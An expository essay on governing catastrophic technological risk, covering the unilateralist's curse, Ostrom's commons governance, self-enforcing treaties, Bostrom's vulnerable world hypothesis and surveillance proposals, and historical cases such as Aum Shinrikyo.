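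Universal coverage also matters more when the people who might cause a catastrophe can move between countries. Suppose five countries remain outside a system of control, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of allowing a catastrophe in the next decade. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41 per cent. Bringing four of the five into a system that works perfectly would reduce it to 10 per cent, so even incomplete coverage would help a lot. But if the people who might cause the catastrophe can move, they may gather in the one country left out, and much of the gain would disappear.

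### The unilateralist's curse

A group can fail to control a shared danger even when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who have accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone, and that person is especially likely to have overestimated the benefits. The same thing happens at auctions. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) points out that the winner has paid more than anyone else there thought the item was worth.

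The paper's clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The mathematics is short. Suppose an action would do more harm than good, and each of n actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that one actor holds back is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The chance that somebody goes ahead is therefore

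1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 5 per cent, this is about 40 per cent for 10 actors and 99 per cent for 100.

The formula assumes that any one actor can carry out the action, that nobody can stop it, and that all are equally likely to err and do so independently. If all hundred actors rely on the same expert, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance that any of them errs stays at 5 per cent. If they form ten independent groups whose members always agree, it is 40 per cent. The model also assumes that everyone cares about the common good and that the action's value doesn't depend on who performs it. It could include selfish or malicious actors only by giving them a higher p, and they would have no reason to adopt the remedies.

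Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning actors make themselves less likely to act alone. Actors can share their information and reasoning, although this may be impossible if the information is itself the danger. They can also allow for the unilateralist's curse privately, by asking how good the action would look if everyone else had judged it a mistake. In one version of the model, there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of four naive actors will take a particular bad action. If each actor instead requires the extra margin of apparent benefit that Bostrom and colleagues calculate is optimal for a group of four, the chance drops to about 9 per cent without any communication. The online post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that the curse is not a flaw in agents as such.

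The third way is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide. Even a rule that the tallest person chooses would work fairly well, because only one person's judgment could then go wrong. If each of five actors has a 5 per cent chance (p) of misjudging, the chance of a mistaken action is 23 per cent if anyone may act, 5 per cent if the tallest decides, and about 0.1 per cent under majority vote. A world authority could also reduce many decisions to one, but on these numbers a vote among independent judges does better than a single ruler. American microbiologists made a similar group decision by consensus in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in 1975.

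These remedies do not require a world government, but they do depend on people's cooperation. The paper considers five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project, a deliberate large-scale intervention in the environment, with consequences for the whole world. Four agree to accept the result of a vote, and the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. The four might fairly refuse the fifth a vote, but that would not stop it from going ahead. National laws do not solve the problem either, because the country that views the action most favourably will be the most likely to permit it.

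Designers of a global treaty also have to worry about the reverse of the curse. When every party must agree, the most pessimistic one decides. If each of 100 governments had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, a rule requiring all of them to ratify would block it 99 per cent of the time.

One objection is that people who defied their colleagues have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone is good on the whole. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential, so that the curse partly corrected for this. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows that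 conformity would have done better. The argument against acting alone is most persuasive for actions like releasing a pathogen, where one mistake could outweigh many successes.

### Sharing without a sovereign

Countries and neighbours usually deal with each other more than once, so one that cheats can lose the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose the two countries play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each will stop cooperating for good if the other ever cheats. Continued cooperation brings 3 points a round, while cheating brings 4 points once and then 1 point a round. Cooperating is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This no longer holds if both know which round is the last. They will cheat in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Real people seldom follow this logic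 all the way. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and the players did not cheat in every round.

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders on an open pasture would inevitably ruin it, and many readers concluded that governments had to step in. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who spent decades studying how people share fisheries, forests and water, disagreed. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), she objects that Hardin's argument treats people like the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, whom the police keep apart, even though villagers can talk to one another and change the rules.

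Ostrom's colleagues compared irrigation systems described in existing case studies. Over 70 per cent of those run by farmers performed well, against 40 per cent of those run by governments. (Ostrom also gives the government figure as seven systems out of twelve, or 58 per cent, but the farmers did better either way.) Farmer-run systems also did better in a later study of Nepal, which eventually covered 229 systems. Such groups do not always succeed. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 11 had no organisation.

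Ostrom could not find any specific rule that worked everywhere, but long-lasting systems tended to share eight features:

1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its legitimate users.
2. Rules that suit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits.
3. A say in the rules for most of the people they affect.
4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties that start very low and rise with repeated violations.
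6. Quick, cheap ways of settling disputes.
7. Government recognition of the users' right to make rules.
8. For resources that belong to a larger system, several layers of organisation.

A review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported the list. Unlike the countries in the repeated game, none of the groups Ostrom's team examined ended cooperation for good to punish a single violation.

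Experiments help to explain the success. Eight students could each invest tokens in a shared resource that lost value if they used it too heavily. They would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total. Standard theory predicted 64, and without communication they invested even more. Once they could talk face to face, they earned much more, although nothing bound them to their promises. When the experimenters simply let them pay to fine each other, they did so too often and wasted much of the gain. Groups that discussed and chose their own system of fines earned 90 per cent of the maximum.

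Outside enforcement can work less well than letting people talk to each other. In rural Colombia, researchers asked villagers to decide how much time to spend harvesting a forest. In five villages, people could talk, while in another five they could not but faced an official limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the limit harvested more. The inspections were weak, so this does not show that strong enforcement would fail, but a global regulator with few inspectors might do some harm to existing cooperation.

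### Treaties that enforce themselves

Ostrom's farmers usually live under a government that could intervene if their arrangements collapsed, but countries have no government above them. Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that nobody can force a country to join an environmental treaty or stay in it, so the treaty has to make membership worthwhile. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett requires that countries join the treaty, that they comply with it, and that it demand a substantial change in what they do. A treaty can easily meet one or two of these requirements by giving up the third.

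He argues that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, failed on all three. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but in 2005 was emitting 30 per cent more than its target. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the same country had to agree to its limit for that period, so it could avoid the penalty by demanding a generous limit or refusing to take part.

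The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. It banned members from trading these chemicals, and products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. The threat was believable because enforcing the ban would protect members from losing production to those countries, though according to Barrett they never had to enforce it. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

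A trade ban can work by changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that whenever one country joins and the other stays out, each loses 2 points from the lost trade. Staying out while the other joins now yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from joining together. If both stay out, they still get 1 each, and a country that joins alone gets −2. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country should join if it is more than 75 per cent confident that the other will. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a global public good can produce at best a coordination game of this sort. Even with a trade ban, countries therefore still need a reason to expect that others will join. The Montreal Protocol supplied one by taking effect only after at least eleven countries,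 accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol did change behaviour, although some economists have suggested that it only formalised what countries would have done anyway. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly through skin cancer, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the substitutes. Barrett doubts that trade restrictions would work as well for climate change, where punishing a large economy would be costly and might start a trade war. They would probably be even less likely to sway a country expecting a decisive military advantage, since it might accept years of lost trade to get it.

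### When a defection cannot be undone

All of these arrangements can survive some cheating. The United States kept steel tariffs that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal until the European Union was about to retaliate in December 2003, and the trading system carried on. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was making a banned CFC again. Other researchers traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, and emissions soon fell, early enough to avoid serious damage to the ozone layer.

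If a single defection is irreversible, retaliation may come too late. The calculation for the repeated prisoner's dilemma assumed that the victim could still withhold cooperation in the next round. A country that could permanently disarm its rival by cheating once would not face that threat, so it would have only the immediate payoffs to consider. Rising penalties fail for a similar reason, since a mild first penalty is useless if the first offence is already decisive. People also cannot improve their rules by trial and error if they would not survive a mistake.

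An irreversible act creates a prisoner's dilemma only if it benefits the actor. A government that understands that a released pathogen would kill its own citizens along with everyone else's has no temptation to release it. The danger then comes from mistakes and from people who want the catastrophe. Talking, sharing evidence and voting can reduce the mistakes, but they do nothing about the people who want the catastrophe.

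Countries can still monitor each other before anything goes wrong, pay poorer countries to take part, and withhold trade from any government that refuses to join. They can also agree to treat an early step as the violation, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan did with secret enrichment plants, which leaves time for warnings and sanctions before anyone has a bomb. This works only if the dangerous act has early steps that outsiders can see. Building an enrichment plant takes years and a large site, whereas someone who already has a dangerous genetic sequence can publish it in seconds.

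## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Inspectors can look for a secret nuclear weapons programme because making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large plants and many workers. Nobody chose this requirement or knew of it when physicists first thought of a nuclear bomb. Bostrom opens his 2019 argument by asking what would have happened if nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make.

### The urn and the easy bomb

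Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet because of luck rather than caution. He counts ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies, so these could be black balls too.

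In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had also realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but few would have listened unless he told them why, which would have spread the secret. Even if he had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out.

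The government could then have tried to remove the ingredients. Bostrom thinks it could not have abolished metal, but after losing a few cities it might have banned glass and seized batteries. In his optimistic version, the government enforces this with paid informants, constant police raids on homes, and on-the-spot execution of anyone caught with the materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put together another bomb.

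Nuclear explosions are not in fact this easy to produce, and one might think they never could have been. In a 2019 conversation with Bostrom, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, suggested that if they were easy, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom answered that some things are easy to do on purpose but hardly ever happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks.

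The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives a more detailed example in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But somebody who understood enough chemistry could make a little oxygen and a strong spark and set the sand alight. Magnesium burns hot enough to pull more oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so the fire would keep spreading. The inhabitants would have had no warning from their planet's long and peaceful past. The example does not show that the Earth has anything similar.

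### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
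2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, especially when countries believe that vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states largely pursue their own interests, such as money, power and comfort, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

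Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers disorder within states, since even a well-run government cannot fully control the people it rules.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and is more than twice the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. World GDP fell by 15 per cent at most in the Great Depression and had largely recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic control. For example, someone who values national sovereignty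 might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

The hypothesis is hard to test against history because the words "at some point" leave the date open. If one invention in 10,000 were a black ball, a civilisation would have about a 90 per cent chance of making 1,000 inventions safely, but less than a 0.01 per cent chance of making 100,000 safely. We would therefore expect a good record so far under many versions of the hypothesis, as well as if it were false.

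Nielsen's "Friendly World Hypothesis" is roughly the opposite, that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. Both hypotheses could be false, since the world could lie somewhere between them. He writes that for most of his life he implicitly believed in the friendly world, and so thought that scientists should pursue basic research aggressively and that governments should restrict only obviously harmful applications. He now doubts that this will always be right.

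### Four types of vulnerability

A technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that members of the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilisation by default. "Easy nukes" is the standard example. No single attacker needs to be able to destroy the world, because hundreds of people acting independently could each destroy a city. A technology that does more harm per use can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen in a year that would kill billions after one release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

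In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because their submarines were hard to find. He imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were very hard to detect, and warheads were so fragile that one explosion could destroy others at a much greater distance than it really could. Whichever country struck first might then have escaped nearly unharmed, so in a crisis neither could have safely waited. Reality may have been closer to this than most strategists believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a time when the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were.

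In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and their combined actions devastate civilisation even if none of them is powerful. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He concedes that human civilisation probably could not have arisen on a planet whose climate was that sensitive to carbon dioxide. In a footnote he therefore suggests a more realistic alternative, in which industry finds far more uses for CFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, and their effect on the climate is dramatic but delayed.

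Type-0 vulnerabilities are accidents in which people adopt a technology that seems worth its risks, and a danger they had not noticed devastates civilisation. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment starts a reaction that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, destroying the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible. Bostrom worries more about a mistake in that calculation than about extraordinary bad luck.

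In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, proved them right. But American scientists did miscalculate the yield of the Castle Bravo test in 1954. They predicted 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. In Bostrom's hypothetical "Castle Bravissimo" scenario, the mistake was in the earlier calculation, and the atmosphere burned.

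This looks like Type-0, since nobody would have meant any harm. But if the scientists had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1 per cent and had needed ten more years to be sure, the leaders of the bomb project would have wanted to wait. They would also have feared that Hitler might not wait, and so might have gone ahead. The cause would then have been rivalry between states, as in Type-2a, except that the rivals would have been risking devastation instead of choosing it. Bostrom separates the types by asking whether the actors would still have gone ahead if they had been able to coordinate. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could put developers in a similar position. The distinction matters in practice because a treaty can restrain rivals who would all like to stop, but it doesn't help when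 everyone wrongly believes the technology is safe.

### Ruling out the alternatives

The hypothesis predicts devastation only if technology keeps advancing, people's motives stay as varied as they are now, and policing and global governance both stay weak. Bostrom considers changing each of these conditions in turn.

Stopping technology altogether would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom calls this a "non-starter", and adds that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he does favour differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would promote better monitoring of disease outbreaks and discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers. An enrichment method that used less energy or a smaller site would make secret bomb programmes easier, and slightly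 cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. The principle makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, since it still matters whether a defence is developed before the weapon it protects against. Scientists sometimes say that if they don't make a discovery, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that if their work made no difference to when the discovery came, they would be wasting their time.

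The principle requires some idea of which technologies are dangerous, but the simple urn gives no clues. Bostrom therefore supposes that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands connect some of them, so that drawing one ball pulls out others. The astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposing a map of possible technologies and the links between them, so that researchers can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He points out that a good car mechanic doesn't need a description of every part to know which groups of parts do what, though a mechanic has seen many broken cars and nobody has seen a civilisation destroyed by its own invention. The map could also help people who want to use dangerous technologies. Nielsen recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that one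 way of making a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out the design.

Inventing a defence in time does not guarantee safety either. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argued that an attacker may need to use a dangerous technology only once, while the defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. The essay's author replied that the outcome depends on relative costs. A virus that costs $5 per infection might be beaten by a vaccine at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents each. That reply is fair for a particular virus, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because it would have to be good enough in every relevant field. Someone must also pay for defences. Nielsen observes that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply,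 and suggests taxing technologies that harm others. Bostrom himself does not regard the principle as a complete solution, because for some technologies attack may keep its advantage over defence permanently.

Changing people's motives would do little about Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. Suppose devastation might take anywhere from one attacker to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed falls between half the old total and the old total. The chance of that is log₁₀ 2 divided by 4, or about 7.5 per cent.

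Ćirković nevertheless wants to shrink the residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he believes radicalises many of the people in the residual. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and Bostrom's arithmetic applies to this proposal too. But Ćirković warns that expanded surveillance could radicalise people even if its designers meant well, in which case one of Bostrom's remedies would worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

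Changing motives is more promising when only a few states hold the dangerous technology. A safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In Type-2b cases there are too many people to persuade. Bostrom guesses that half the world's population might do something harmful to save less than 1 per cent of their income. If a great moral improvement raised that threshold to 2 per cent, it would prevent disaster only where the harmful act saved people between 1 and 2 per cent of their income.

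The remaining alternatives are more specific. Governments can keep dangerous information secret, but others may rediscover it. They can restrict access to materials, but not if the materials are as common as glass. They can threaten punishment, but the apocalyptic residual would not be deterred. Researchers can be more careful, but one laboratory's caution is of little use if others rush ahead. Bostrom rejects each of these as a general solution but recommends most of them for particular dangers.

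A single measure is unlikely to be a general solution, but several partial measures could be combined. Four measures that each independently stopped 90 per cent of attempts would together let through one in 10,000. In practice they would not be independent, because a simple recipe that used common materials would defeat both secrecy and material controls. Combined measures might therefore be enough against a pathogen that is difficult to make, but nearly useless against easy nukes.

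*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that surveillance is unnecessary because vaccines, drugs or protective equipment could stop a deadly engineered virus. A commenter replied that if they could, the virus would not be a Type-1 vulnerability, since by definition such a technology devastates civilisation by default. The author objected that this makes the need for surveillance trivial. Both have a point. If a technology is specified as one that defeats every ordinary protection, it follows almost automatically that extraordinary protection is needed. But the elimination argument cannot establish that any such technology exists. That requires evidence about biology, physics and engineering.

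### Policing people and governing states

Bostrom is left with two remedies. Preventive policing would let states monitor people and stop them before they carried out forbidden acts. Strong global governance would make states cooperate even when they had powerful reasons to refuse. The four types of vulnerability require different combinations of these remedies.

| Type | Preventive policing | Global governance |
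|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (easy nukes) | Essential, because some attackers cannot be deterred | Needed if any state refuses to police its own people |
| Type-2a (safe first strike) | Of doubtful help, and possibly harmful | Essential, to stop states from using the technology |
| Type-2b (worse global warming) | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Essential, to make every state do its part |
| Type-0 (surprising strangelets) | Little direct help | Useful for holding others back once somebody has noticed the danger |

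Better policing might make a Type-2a vulnerability worse because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. For Type-2b, a state can usually find and punish polluters afterwards, and a few escaping does not matter much. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a gang that grows by killing everyone who refuses to join, which police might have to stop early.

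With effective global governance, Bostrom writes, the solution to a safe first strike "becomes trivial", because the authority can simply forbid states to use the weapon. It could order them to dismantle their arsenals under inspection, or keep some nuclear weapons itself in case a state cheated. This is true, but it assumes that the hard part, setting up the authority, is already done. The governments that rejected the plans of 1946 understood how an authority might forbid nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on who would run it.

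Bostrom says less about Type-0 vulnerabilities, in which a technology carries a hidden danger. Policing and governance would not reveal the danger, and a mistake by a single authority might affect everybody. He claims only that the two remedies together would deal with "most" vulnerabilities.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how intensive preventive policing could become. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the system alerts a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with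 enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, hides faces unless an investigation needs them, and helps human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost of surveillance fell to around $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion. That was under 1 per cent of world GDP adjusted for price differences between countries, and slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. The $140 figure is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost to build. Bostrom thinks that at this price the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

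Employing people to judge alarms could use up much of the budget. Suppose half the money pays for officers who earn $20,000 a year. There would be one officer for about every 290 people. Each post needs just over four officers to cover the whole week, so there would be one officer on duty for about every 1,200 people. If every tag gave one false alarm a day, that officer would have to judge 50 an hour. The Panopticon therefore depends on AI that can recognise the early stages of an attack with very few false alarms, including kinds of attack that nobody has seen before.

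In milder versions, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear the tag, or the system might show suspicious footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens and pass it to the authorities only if ten of them voted to. Other measures could be harsher. Bostrom expects that after easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

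### Building it in advance

Bostrom thinks it is unsafe to wait until the danger is obvious, even if people would accept such measures then, because a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, far longer than the hours or days of warning in his example of the blogger. International agreements are slow too. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and scrapping most of their weapons would have reduced the danger and saved a large part of the more than $10 trillion that they and others spent. Yet after decades of effort they had made only limited progress. Bostrom adds that the remedy could even be needed before the danger is clearly seen, if people can deny the danger or if governments cannot explain it without giving away the recipe.

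He suggests that governments could build the system and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and it would still be risky because a later ruler would only have to switch the system on. To reduce the risk, designers could require several independent parties to approve each use and give officials only the information they needed. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. It might, but governments could panic anyway, and they would then have a finished system to misuse.

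The timing argument is strongest for Type-1 vulnerabilities that anyone can exploit as soon as they read about them. It is weaker where the harm builds up slowly. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol after scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer, and still avoided the worst of the damage. Preparation can also be much less drastic than a Panopticon. In the conversation transcribed by Amara, Bostrom points out that if only four or five places in the world made DNA to order, governments could tighten control there later if necessary.

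### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His pro tanto reason supports only policing that can reliably prevent acts almost everybody strongly opposes, and global governance that can prevent the worst coordination failures. Neither would have to extend to the rest of politics.

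Journalists often simplified Bostrom's argument. In 2019 the news site Futurism wrote that Bostrom argues mass surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity. It quoted his statement that "we will eventually reach it and pull it out" but omitted the question just before it, about what would follow if the urn contains a black ball. The article did end with his warning about "huge downsides". *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, likewise said that he had argued in favour of mass surveillance.

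The investor Peter Thiel goes further. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024, he attributes to Bostrom a proposal for a world government that would stop dangerous technologies and force people "to not have too diverse a set of views". Bostrom considers changing people's motives but concludes that this would give very partial protection, and he does not propose forcing opinions on anyone. Earlier in the interview, the host reads out a sentence from the paper but adds a list of dangers and omits the word "reliably". The omission turns a claim about what would reliably solve coordination problems into a claim about what is needed to solve them at all. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel later listed Bostrom among people who "argue for world government to stop science". Bostrom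 says nearly the opposite, that strong policing and governance would make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development".

Sympathetic readers also overstate the argument. In the Amara transcript, Anderson concludes that charging ahead with technology and ignoring the consequences is "just not an option". Bostrom replies that it is a tempting option and might work, but would leave the world exposed to a black ball. Nielsen loosely summarises the hypothesis as saying that intelligent species may almost inevitably wipe themselves out, which is much worse than losing 15 per cent of the population. Ćirković complains that Bostrom almost never departs from the picture of invention as random drawing. In doing so, he overlooks the textured balls and Bostrom's discussion of which technologies to delay.

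Bostrom is partly responsible for the confusion. The summary at the top of his paper states that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with discoveries that put mass destruction within everyone's reach. A hurried reader can easily miss the condition. He also describes the Panopticon in detail but says "almost nothing about the potential downsides", on the ground that people already know them. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call the hypothesis the most dramatic indication so far of where an "uncritical embrace of security logics" may lead. "Uncritical" is too strong, since Bostrom deliberately gave his surveillance necklace an Orwellian name, but he did leave most of the case against the Panopticon to others.

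## Dangerous individuals and dangerous inventions: testing the premises

An easy bomb or a deadly pathogen would devastate civilisation by default only if enough people were willing to use it and enough of them succeeded. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He reasons that among billions of people, some will always be willing to do almost anything out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He cites no surveys or crime figures for the estimate.

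### How many people would do it?

One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000 people. Suppose 1 per cent of them have the necessary skill, all of those try, and 10 per cent of those who try succeed. The table compares this case with Esvelt's guess of about a thousand zealots and with a much smaller residual. The last column assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others.

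| Share of people willing | Number willing | Number with the skill | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 80 | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 8 million | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 8% |

At least one success could be anything from fairly unlikely to nearly certain, depending on a number that nobody has measured. The chance also grows with the length of the period, because new people replace those who die or change their minds. If the expected number of successes is 0.08 per decade, the chance of at least one in a century is about 55 per cent.

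The calculation treats skill and motive as unrelated, but people with the skill may be less likely than others to have the motive, or more likely. A biologist trains for years among colleagues who might notice something odd, and has a career to lose. On the other hand, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog found far more engineers among Islamist militants than chance would predict.

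The harm done by each success matters too. If each bomb killed 2 million people, eight bombs would kill 16 million, and it would take about 600 to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. A single release of a bad enough pathogen could reach it. For a pathogen that would kill a billion people, even 0.08 expected releases means 80 million expected deaths. Such a pathogen would satisfy the danger premise without making devastation "extremely likely", which the vulnerable world hypothesis requires.

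Airline pilots provide a rough check on the one-in-a-million figure, since each of them could kill hundreds of people at work. Since 1994, investigators have concluded about five times that a pilot crashed an airliner on purpose, though other investigators disputed two of these findings. With perhaps 250,000 airline pilots worldwide over that period, this is somewhat less than one case per million pilots per year. Over a whole career, the rate would be well above one in a million. But airlines screen their pilots, and a suicidal person who kills strangers along with himself does not necessarily want to kill a billion people, including everyone he knows.

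Most terrorists appear to want something other than mass death. The analyst Brian Jenkins observed in 1975 that they wanted a large audience rather than a large death toll. Al-Qaeda was an exception. It killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, and it had a trained biologist, Yazid Sufaat, spend months trying to grow anthrax in Afghanistan, apparently without producing a usable weapon. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked with the bacterium for years. Some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin, so the sender was probably not trying to kill as many people as possible.

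### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale and had unusual resources. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and taught that killing people could benefit their souls. By 1995 the cult had a great deal of money and around 10,000 members in Japan, including graduates in chemistry, biology and medicine.

The cult's biological weapons failed completely. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but as far as anyone knows nobody caught the disease, because the cult had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Its attempts to use botulinum toxin also failed.

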